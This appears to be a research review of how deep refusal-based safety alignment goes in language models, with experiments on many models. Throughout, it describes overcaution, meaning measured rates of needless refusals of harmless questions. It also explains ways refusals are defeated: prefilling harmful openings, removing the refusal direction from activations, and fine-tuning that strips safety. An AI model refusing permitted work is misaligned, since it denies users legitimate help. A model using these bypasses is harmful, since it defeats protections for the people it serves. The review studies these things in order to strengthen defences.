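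A formal definition has the same problem. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) defines alignment as shallow when the model is well aligned over the first few tokens and, after some position, its distribution stays within a small distance ε of the base model's. Whether a model qualifies depends on ε. Half a nat is not obviously small, since in the two-token example it is the difference between a 50/50 choice and near certainty.

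Some of the decline is probably unrelated to safety. Later tokens are often easier to guess because there is more text to go on, so the predictions of any two competent models tend to converge. Bach and colleagues counted the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did. On harmful requests, the count fell from 45 in the first three positions to 35 from position 15 onwards, and on harmless requests it fell from 30 to 25. They used a Llama 3.1 base model and a Llama 3 aligned model for this comparison, so the change of version may account for part of the gap. Qi and colleagues also mention earlier work in which the difference faded in the same way on ordinary requests.

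Output probabilities also may not reflect everything the network represents internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) confirmed that newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, still often continue a harmful answer once it has started. But in the open models, the researchers could detect the harm from internal states. Partway through an answer, they inserted the marker tokens that normally open the model's turn, and trained a linear classifier on the internal state at those tokens. It separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, even hundreds of tokens in. The same kind of classifier did much worse on the last ordinary token.

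When Zhang and colleagues let a well-aligned model continue from the inserted marker, it usually refused, so the weights can still produce a refusal deep into an answer. But the marker acted as a new beginning for the model, which fits the idea that these models have learned to refuse at the start of a turn. The classifier's high accuracy doesn't prove that alignment training created the signal it detects, because representing whether a passage is about something harmful also helps a model predict text.

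*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, sensibly concludes that locating refusal in one place supports the view that some refusal behaviour is modular, but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to an unchanged model.

### Newer models, and models that reason first

More recent chat models still tend to open their refusals in recognisable ways. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of a single leading token, such as "I", as a proxy for refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Among open-ended questions, that probability is higher for those the models often refuse than for those they never refuse. Refusal-gated decoding relies on the same pattern, though it misses some refusals that begin by deflecting.

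Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the answer, so their first tokens belong to that chain of thought. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied small Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its large reasoning model, R1. Nearly all their outputs began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in a refusal, so a reader could not tell from these openings whether the model would refuse.

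The opening still had a strong effect. When the team forced the first token to be a safety-related word such as "Safety", the share of harmful answers fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version. Phrases of up to eight tokens did little better and often worse. Some of the drop in harmful answers may come from over-caution. With a full sentence about safety at the start, the Llama version's error rate on XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals, rose from 5.2% to 22.4%.

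Forcing a token shows that the opening can affect whether a model refuses, but not how much it does so when the model writes freely. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, came closer to measuring this by resampling. They sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five final answers for each chain. In all four models, answers varied much less within one chain than across all five, which would not happen if refusal depended only on the prompt. For GPT-OSS-20B, the chain of thought almost completely determined whether the model refused.

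They then picked 32 prompts per model on which different chains led to opposite outcomes, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In the same DeepSeek Llama model, the outcome was often settled after one sentence. One opening could lead to the same outcome almost every time, while another with nearly the same meaning almost always led to the opposite outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled gradually over the whole chain. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model learned to copy the form of deliberation without its function. However, the two models also differ in size, and the researchers chose these prompts because the reasoning decided the outcome.

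Two papers disagree about where refusal fails inside reasoning models. *First Token Matters* reports that the internal refusal signal collapses at the first generated token. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, report that in poorly aligned reasoning models the signal stays high throughout the reasoning and drops at the last few tokens before the answer. They saw little or no drop in better-aligned models, such as Qwen3's thinking version. Both teams examined DeepSeek's small models but measured the signal differently. One projected internal states onto directions taken from a related chat model, and the other trained a classifier on the final tokens of other texts. Until someone reconciles these findings, the resampling results are the better guide because they are based on the models' behaviour.

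Where the per-token divergence is highest also depends on how the model was trained. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess a request before deciding whether to answer it. Its divergence from an unaligned version trained in the same format spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, reports that the divergence stays high throughout the answer for harmful requests and low for general ones. Refusal is therefore concentrated in the first few words only under particular training methods.

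### Models that do not write from left to right

Ordinary language models write the tokens at the front of the text first, so no experiment on them can separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of when it was written. Diffusion language models make this possible.

A diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks. At each step, the network takes the whole sequence as input and gives a probability distribution over tokens for every position. The decoding procedure fills some of the blanks with their most likely tokens, which then stay fixed. The network uses the added text to update its predictions for the remaining blanks, and the process repeats until none are left. A word in the middle of the answer can therefore be final while the first word is still blank.

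*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with 8 and 7 billion parameters. About 97% of LLaDA's safe answers to ordinary harmful requests followed a pattern like "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". The words "sorry" and "can't" most often became the leading candidate within the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. Because refusal came early in both steps and positions, this observation alone doesn't separate the two.

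The team therefore always inserted the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." before the first step and varied only its position in the 128-token answer. The table gives the share of the base versions' answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled harmful.

| Where the refusal sentence stood | LLaDA base | Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence supplied | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| At the start | 7.7% | 10.9% |
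| 12.5% of the way in | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| 25% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| 75% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

Position clearly matters, since the same sentence at the same step worked far better at the start of the answer. But a refusal placed three-quarters of the way through still halved LLaDA's share of harmful answers, presumably because the network could use the later sentence when filling in the text before it. The classifier may also have been less likely to label a text harmful if it contained an apology. In Dream, the late refusal made little difference. The aligned versions could also be pushed towards harmful answers, again most strongly at the start.

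To test timing, Wang and colleagues let decoding run normally up to a chosen step. If "sorry" or "can't" was then the top candidate for any blank, they fixed it there immediately. In the base models, this reduced harmful answers when done in the first few steps, but the benefit had largely gone after step 8. They conclude that timing itself matters, though the evidence is less clean than it is for position. By a later step, the front of the answer may already be full, so a token fixed late is often also further back. The intervention also does nothing when neither word is the top candidate for any blank, and how often that happens can change from step to step. Together, the two experiments suggest that a refusal has most influence when it comes at the start of the answer and is fixed before the rest, two conditions that coincide in ordinary models because they write from left to right.

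To study how refusals get lost, Wang and colleagues also compiled a set of refusal-related tokens for each model and tracked them over the first 16 positions.

| | Refusal token led at some step | Model committed to one | Average steps the signal lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safe answers | 100% | 98% | 21.3 |
| LLaDA, unsafe answers | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 |
| Dream, safe answers | 100% | 100% | 18.8 |
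| Dream, unsafe answers | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 |

They read this as evidence that unsafe answers usually contain a refusal that fades before the decoder makes it final. The 98% and 96% are probably too high, because the token sets include words as general as "but", "information" and "provide". The team screened out common words by checking them against programming tasks, where such words are rare anyway. The difference in how long the signal lasted is more convincing, because the team used the same loose sets for safe and unsafe answers.

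If some refusals fade during decoding, a different decoding rule should recover a few of them. The team's rule keeps a refusal token once it has stayed strong for three steps in a row near the beginning of the answer, without changing the weights. On HarmBench, a harder set of harmful requests, harmful answers fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream, while accuracy on school mathematics problems barely changed. In those recovered cases, the weights supported a refusal that the usual decoding rule had passed over. The new rule did not prevent most of LLaDA's harmful answers.

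Training can also account for the freer order in which diffusion models write. *A2D* (2025) argues that refusal training designed for left-to-right writing is ill-suited to these models because it relies on the refusal having a fixed position. *A2D* instead trains the model to predict the end-of-answer token at any blank when the content is harmful.

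## Why does training favour the opening words, and can refusal be trained deeper?

Training changes the opening words most because a model that doesn't yet refuse mainly needs to learn how to start a refusal. Even a base model can usually continue a refusal once it has begun. Developers can train refusal deeper by having the model practise switching to a refusal after a harmful start. This works, but less well further into an answer, and some versions make the model refuse many requests needlessly.

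### Why later tokens contribute little

For each training example, a program calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would alter a measure of error called the loss. It then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. When the examples are refusals, the loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the gradient on that token's logit has size 1 − p.

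Suppose a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02. The gradient on that token's logit then has size 0.98. A few words into the refusal, the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.95, so the gradient on that token's logit has size 0.05, about a twentieth as large.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* turns this idea into a proof. "Autoregressive consistency" is its name for a model's tendency to carry on as a text began. The argument runs as follows:

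1. Assume that, after some position in each training answer, the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. The assumption covers harmful answers as well as refusals.
2. The softmax Jacobian is a table of how much each token's probability changes when each logit changes. Its squared entries add up to no more than 1 − Σ pᵢ². At the late positions this is less than 1 − (1 − ε)², and so less than 2ε.
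3. The weights affect the probabilities only through the logits. If the logits' response to the weights has size at most C, the response of the late probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε).
4. The late tokens therefore add little to the gradient, and the update hardly changes their probabilities.
5. Because those probabilities have hardly changed, the assumption still roughly holds at the next update, and the argument repeats.

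Training therefore changes the opening of a response and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. In safety training the rejected answer is the harmful one, and its later tokens are also easy to predict once the answer has begun, so training does little to make them less likely.

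The opening gets a larger gradient than the later token because the loss is a logarithm. The Jacobian bound alone doesn't explain this, since an unlikely token's probability p also responds weakly to its own logit. That response is p(1 − p), about 0.02 for the opening token and 0.05 for the later one, and the slope of the logarithm divides it by p.

The weakest part of the proof is its first step. The paper measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to the actual next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. These probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the bound in step 2 becomes 1, and the sum it limits is always below 1, so the proof no longer constrains it. The simple calculation still gives the opening token a larger gradient, but a later token with a probability of 0.5 has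 a gradient of 0.5, which is about half the opening token's instead of a twentieth.

The paper acknowledges that the measurements support only a weaker version of its assumption, and argues that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would work. That is reasonable, but the weaker version predicts only that training favours the opening, not that later tokens stay almost unchanged. The proof also limits the learning rate so that the weights move only a short distance in total, so it describes light fine-tuning better than long training.

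Bach and colleagues argue instead that training favours the opening words because early tokens influence every later prediction. The weights that process them therefore receive gradients from many parts of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own part. This would be true of any text, so it can't explain why the opening of a refusal matters so much more than the opening of a recipe. A measurement by Qi and colleagues fits the predictability account better. During the fine-tuning that undid Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals, the first few tokens had by far the highest loss and also the largest gradients.

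### Openings that never come up

A simpler reason is that ordinary training contains almost no examples of a model starting a harmful answer and then refusing. As Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it wrote itself. If it always opens with a refusal, it is never penalised for what it would write after a different opening, because none of the scored answers begins that way.

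A small calculation shows how the training signal for later words disappears. Suppose a model opens with compliance with probability *a*, and then continues into harmful content with probability *b*. The chance of harm is *ab*. Its slope is ab(1 − a) with respect to the logit behind the opening, and ab(1 − b) with respect to the logit behind the continuation. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.9, the slopes are 0.225 and 0.045, so training mainly changes the opening. Once *a* has fallen to 0.001, with *b* still at 0.9, the slope for the continuation is only 0.00009. Training has almost stopped, but the model would still follow a compliant opening with harmful content nine times out of ten.

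Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a general version of this. The training signal at each position is the covariance between the expected harm once that token is chosen and the gradient of the token's log probability. If the first k tokens already settle how harmful the answer will be, the covariance is zero at every later position. Young calls k the harm horizon and concludes that better optimisation of the standard objective can't produce deep alignment. This conclusion holds only if the first k tokens settle the outcome completely. In the example above, the model turns back 10% of the time, so the later signal is weak but not zero.

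The theory would also explain why *ShallowDefend* found that some models that assess a request before answering differ most from their untrained versions near the written decision. These models settle the outcome later in the response, so the training signal should also be strongest later. *ShallowDefend* supports this by showing that changing the stated decision could make the reply either safer or less safe.

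A language model uses the same weights at every position, so training that changes the opening words also changes later predictions. Young predicts that an aligned model's late probabilities will differ from the base model's, but that this won't make it more likely to switch to refusing partway through an answer. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. If the prediction is right, the half a nat of divergence that Bach and colleagues measured late in Llama 3.1 8B's answers may be a side effect of training the opening rather than a sign of deeper alignment.

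### Training on answers that turn back

Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

−ln p(r | x, first k tokens of h)

Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100, and the refusal began partway through the harmful answer. Only the refusal tokens counted towards the loss, so the model didn't learn to write the harmful part. A refusal is very improbable partway through a harmful answer, so these examples produce a large gradient deep in the answer. They had a weight of 0.2 in the objective. The other 0.8 was for reproducing the model's original answers to harmless requests, to preserve its general abilities.

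When given the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model gave a harmful response in 42% to 57% of cases and the retrained model in 3% to 5%. Refusal also became less dependent on decoding. When the researchers tried many sampling settings, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on one benchmark and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. General quality dropped slightly, with the model's win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Prompts designed to defeat the model's refusals still worked, but about half as often as before.

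Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, kept this kind of example and added a second term to the loss:

−Σₜ ln p("sorry" | x, first t − 1 tokens of h)

This trains the model to say "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer gives it 200 places to practise turning back instead of one. The team tested Llama 3 70B against six methods of getting round refusals. After ordinary safety training, the methods succeeded 70.6% of the time on average. Adding the turning-back examples alone lowered this to 47.3%, adding the second term alone lowered it to 14.6%, and adding both lowered it to 8.8%. Scores for general helpfulness hardly changed, and the safety results held up under different sampling strategies. The new training also raised the share of refusal words that came after the start of the answer from 20% to between 50% and 55%.

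Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They first made four DeepSeek models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, which lowered the models' average safety score from 58 to 37 out of 100.

During training, the team therefore began some of the model's chains of thought with flawed reasoning from another model. This reasoning was unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. The model wrote the rest and was rewarded based on its final answer, so it could score well only by abandoning the flawed reasoning. The gradient covered only the tokens it wrote itself. Supplying the openings directly fixes the problem that harmful ones seldom come up in the model's own samples.

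The method improved safety scores by an average of 12.3% on plainly harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones, compared with the same reinforcement learning without flawed starts. These gains also appeared on ordinary prompts, where the model generated all the reasoning itself. The method also preserved mathematical ability.

### How far the effect reaches

Qi and colleagues trained their model to switch from a harmful answer to a refusal within the first 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested models trained this way after 500 tokens of harmful text. Gemma 2 9B with this training refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model.

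Zhang and colleagues got better results by changing decoding, turning their insertion of the model's turn marker into a routine check. Every 100 tokens or so, the decoding program added the marker and let the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contained a refusal, the program returned the refusal and ended the answer. On most well-aligned models, this produced refusals more than 95% of the time at every depth. The protection lasts only as long as the operator runs the check, whereas the effects of recovery training stay in the weights.

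*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* found a limit other than depth. Training on harmful openings helped less when harmful text appeared later, in an answer that had begun safely. The paper's alternative method considers 32 positions in each training refusal, finds the one where harmful text would be most likely to make the current model abandon the refusal, and trains the model to return to it from there. For Llama 2 7B, this cut the rate of harmful answers after late harmful text from 18–34% to 3–6%. When the harmful text came at the start, it did no better than the simpler training, so each method worked best on the kind of case used in its training.

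Training a model to turn back from a harmful answer more reliably also moves it further from the base model. Young shows that a penalty of strength β for failing to turn back adds β to the log-odds of turning back. If the base model would turn back with probability 0.001, a β of 5 raises this to 13%, with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats from the base model. Reaching 91% takes a β of 9.2 and increases the divergence to 6 nats. This divergence occurs on text that is already harmful, but because all positions share the same weights, some of the change could affect ordinary answers too.

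Refusal can also be fragile inside the network, where it may depend heavily on a single internal signal. In Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a version of Llama 3 8B with recovery training gave harmful answers 77.7% of the time once that signal was removed. The team's remedy was to remove the signal at random during training, so that the model had to learn to refuse without relying on it. At each layer and token, the internal state h becomes

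h′ = h − Q M r (r · h)

The vector r has length 1 and points in the direction of the refusal signal. Q is drawn once per layer and M once per token in that layer, and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The team set p to 0.5, so both are 1 a quarter of the time. Training uses the usual loss for producing a refusal, and some examples begin with 20 to 25 harmful tokens.

The retrained Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time when the signal was removed. The method also needs recovery examples, because without them the model still gave harmful responses after 83.7% of harmful openings. The gains varied by model. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 36.9% of the time without the signal, and one kind of disguised request still worked on Mistral 7B in 73.5% of cases. On Llama 3 8B, accuracy in school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 72.4%, and a conversation score fell from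 6.9 to 5.9. Ordinary refusal training on the same data also lowered both scores.

### Needless refusals

A model that learns to say "sorry" at any point in a response may start refusing harmless questions. Yuan and colleagues' method raised needless refusals on XSTest from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 borderline questions to the training data brought the rate down to 18.0%, but raised the average success rate of the six jailbreak methods from 8.8% to 13.2%. The drop in needless refusals is worth that rise, but the added questions came from XSTest, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of question.

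Recovery training doesn't always make a model more cautious. Zhang and colleagues found a needless refusal rate of 12.8% in the recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B and 14.0% in the original. Xie and colleagues compared three kinds of training on the same data, which included 500 examples meant to reduce needless refusals. The table gives the share of 200 harmless questions that each model refused.

| Model | Ordinary refusal training | With recovery examples | With recovery examples and random signal removal |
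|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 20.0% | 29.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.0% | 43.0% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.0% | 36.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 20.0% | 28.5% | 30.5% |

Neither method has a consistent effect across the four models. On Llama 3 8B, though, removing the signal more often increased needless refusals, from 20.0% with no removal to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1.

Peng and colleagues address the problem by training the model to recover from needless caution as well as from harmful reasoning. Their method improved helpfulness on harmless requests that sound alarming by an average of 7.8% over standard reinforcement learning. The balance between safety and helpfulness still depends on how many training prompts begin with flawed reasoning and how long that reasoning is.

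### Protecting the first tokens during later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune an aligned model for a particular job, which can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. Recovery training makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, especially if the data are harmful. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a loss that restricts changes to the first few tokens and leaves the rest of the answer freer to change. For each token, the loss is

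(2 / βₜ) × ln(1 + exp(βₜ Δₜ))

where Δₜ is the log probability of the token under the original aligned model minus its log probability under the model being fine-tuned. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by 2 / (1 + exp(−βₜ Δₜ)). This multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model. A larger βₜ makes it shrink sooner.

The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as probable as it was, the multiplier is 0.48 for the first token, 0.02 for the next four and 0.89 for the rest. Training can therefore keep changing the later tokens long after it has almost stopped changing the second to fifth.

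After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of test requests with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constrained loss. Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised the rate from 1.5% to 23.4% with the ordinary loss and to 3.2% with the constrained loss, and the constrained model's summaries were nearly as good as the ordinary model's. The constrained loss reduced performance more in mathematics, where Llama's accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%, although Gemma 7B's accuracy did not fall.

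These results are some of the best evidence that refusal in these models depends on the opening, since limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens preserved most of it. But the method preserves shallow alignment without making it deeper. It helps a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and controls the loss, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune without it. The method would probably also do less for a reasoning model that always begins with "Okay" and only later refuses or complies.

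*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) constrains safety-related tokens instead. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify news, using data that included harmful examples. With the constraint, harmfulness scores on three test sets were 1.0% to 2.6%, compared with 15.7% to 84.5% when the researchers only added safe examples to the data. Classification accuracy was 87.8% with the constraint and 90.8% with the added examples.

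## Is the decision to refuse made before the first word is written?

For most prompts, the decision is largely made before the first word. The model processes the whole prompt before it produces any text, and researchers can usually predict from its internal state at that point whether it will refuse. No sampling has happened yet, so that state depends only on the weights and the prompt. But when refusing and complying are about equally likely, the outcome depends on which tokens the decoder picks.

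### Reading the internal state

For every token it processes, the network keeps a list of a few thousand numbers called activations. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it:

new activations = old activations + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), or feed-forward part, works on each token separately. The network computes its logits from the list *h*, the final token's activations after the last layer.

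In a chat model, the prompt format adds a few fixed tokens after the request to end the user's turn and start the model's. The activations at these tokens can hold information about the entire request, so studies of refusal often examine them.

A linear readout, or probe, turns the activations into a single score:

score = u · h + c

Researchers fit u and c to examples labelled as refusals or non-refusals, then test the readout on new prompts. They usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen non-refusal. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect readout gives 1.

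When a model refuses in stock phrases, a probe can score highly just by detecting the next word, because logits are linear readouts of the last layer, and so is the gap between the logits of "I" and "Sure". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found this in Qwen3-1.7B, though the model was refusing because it lacked knowledge, not because a request was harmful. The ten tokens that the refusal direction favoured most were all variants of "as", because nearly all the refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff".

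### One direction or several?

The best-known result on refusal inside the network comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open chat models that are now old. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of possible activations. They did this for every layer and every fixed token after the request, and kept the direction that best controlled refusal.

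Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Because Arditi and colleagues always decoded greedily, these changes can't be due to sampling. But they altered the activations during both the prompt and the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that refusal was determined before the first word.

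Later work found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones, sets of directions formed by adding several basic ones in any positive proportions, and reports that directions sampled from inside a cone also control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes separate directions for different kinds of requests that a model should decline. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes the number of dimensions as still unclear, partly because refusing for safety may differ from refusing for other reasons. The number also depends on training, since Xie and colleagues trained models to refuse even with the main direction removed.

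### Recognising harm and refusing

A model can comply with a request it represents as harmful, or refuse one it represents as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the model's activations. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, while at the last token of the whole prompt they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

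To check whether the harmfulness direction was just another refusal direction, the team added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless request's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader of the team's forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that a model that answers "No" hasn't refused anything. The team replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the words that models use to refuse more likely. That would fit the finding about "as" in Qwen3-1.7B.

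*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar test, in which the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first but none in a better-controlled rerun.

Refusal also seems to develop later in training than moral understanding. Reblitz-Richardson tracked both in OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral text had almost reached their final form by the end of pre-training, and alignment training then rotated them by about 40 degrees. The aligned model's refusal direction was about 81 degrees from its closest equivalent in the base model, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. Alignment training therefore built refusal mostly from scratch, in a network that could already distinguish moral from neutral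 text.

Zhao and colleagues used a model's own harmfulness signal, which is separate from its refusal signal, to detect harmful requests. Their detector did about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better, and it kept working after fine-tuning made the model comply with such requests. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that detecting harm is more likely to lead to a refusal.

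Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, found a similar gap in Gemma-3-27B. They used a second network to translate activations into short English descriptions, which a judge model labelled as neutral, concerned about safety or refusing. Gemma refused 14 of 20 unsafe medical requests and complied with the other six. While Gemma was reading, the safety label appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it refused and all six it complied with, but for none of 20 harmless questions. The refusal label appeared for only five of the 14 refused requests while Gemma was reading them, but for all 14 while it was writing its answers.

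Hauke and colleagues conclude that the commitment to refuse seems to form during decoding. They used greedy decoding, so chance can't have decided the outcome. Their result shows only when refusal becomes visible in one layer through one translator, which may also add knowledge of its own. The sample is also small.

### Copying refusal from one model to another

If refusal comes from the weights, copying the right weights into a model that complies should make it refuse. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tried this in *Localizing Safety Alignment* with two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had extra safety training. The first pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the DeepSeek reasoning model it came from, and the second was a safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B and its counterpart. The DeepSeek model, which received the copied weights, had already learned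 to reason and answer questions, so it isn't a base model in the strict sense.

The researchers copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its counterpart and sampled answers at T = 0.6. For each of three benchmarks, they used 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the counterpart answered. They counted the refusals by hand, and the table gives the number out of 30.

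| Weights copied | RealSafe: TwinPrompt | RealSafe: SGXSTest | RealSafe: AdvBench | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights did in every column. In a larger test of the RealSafe pair, MLP weights restored 61 refusals out of 100 and attention weights restored 8. MLP weights also caused more refusals of harmless prompts, 33 out of 100 compared with 2 for attention weights.

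However, the MLPs contain about four times as many weights as the attention parts in Llama 3.1 8B and about seven times as many in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen design that DeepSeek used. The experiment therefore shows that most of the transferable refusal lies in the MLPs, but not that a typical MLP weight matters more than a typical attention weight.

Reblitz-Richardson's measurements in OLMo-3 also show a larger role for attention. MLPs contribute only 38% of what the network writes at the last prompt token, where refusal takes shape. Both findings can be true. For example, MLPs may detect harm at earlier tokens, and attention may then move the result to the end of the prompt.

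Zong and colleagues next copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers. The middle layers probably matter more than the others, but no single block accounts for most of the refusal. A search that added the most useful block first began with layers 8 to 11 in all six combinations of model pair and benchmark. In the Llama pair, however, that block alone restored only two, zero and one refusals out of 30 on the three benchmarks. On SGXSTest, it tied with other blocks in both pairs and was chosen by a tie-break that counted other safe answers. In the larger RealSafe test, it restored 13 refusals out of 100, and the next best block, layers 20 to 23, restored 11.

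The effects of copying blocks separately also don't sum to the effect of copying them together. On TwinPrompt, the eight Llama blocks restored three refusals in total when copied one at a time, but 21 when copied together. In the RealSafe pair, the blocks restored 25 in total when copied separately and 19 when copied together. The same is true of whole components. On SGXSTest, the Llama attention weights restored no refusals and the MLP weights restored four, although the complete safety-trained model had refused all 30 prompts. This is probably because each layer works on what earlier layers produce, so a copied layer may not work properly without the layers it trained with.

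Small differences in these counts mean little. At T = 0.6, the counterpart might refuse some of the prompts on another run, which could account for several of the single-digit results. Zong and colleagues report that adding a block can reduce refusals, as when the seventh RealSafe block lowered the count from 64 to 61 out of 100, but sampling alone could easily cause a drop of that size.

### Models that reason first

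Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little sign that reasoning models put off the decision until they have worked through the request. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A linear readout at the first token of the chain of thought predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, whether the final answer would be a refusal. The decoder has already picked that token, but knowing only which token it was predicted the outcome hardly better than chance. In further readouts, the signal rose sharply near the end of the prompt.

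Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at several points and sampled eight final answers from each. With only the first 20% of the reasoning, answers from the same cut agreed at least as much as if about 19 in 20 had the same outcome. The reasoning sometimes switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the answer. When the team turned reasoning off, the most common outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

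These are fairly small models, but *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports similar results for larger ones. Turning reasoning on changed the rate of explicit refusals by at most 1.5 percentage points in four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The rate can stay about the same even if a model refuses different prompts.

Early decisions sometimes occur outside refusal too. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a linear readout could often predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. *Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite in a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. Through the first three-quarters of the model's reasoning, a readout predicted the choice no better than one based on the text alone, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68. By the end of the reasoning, its AUROC had reached 0.976.

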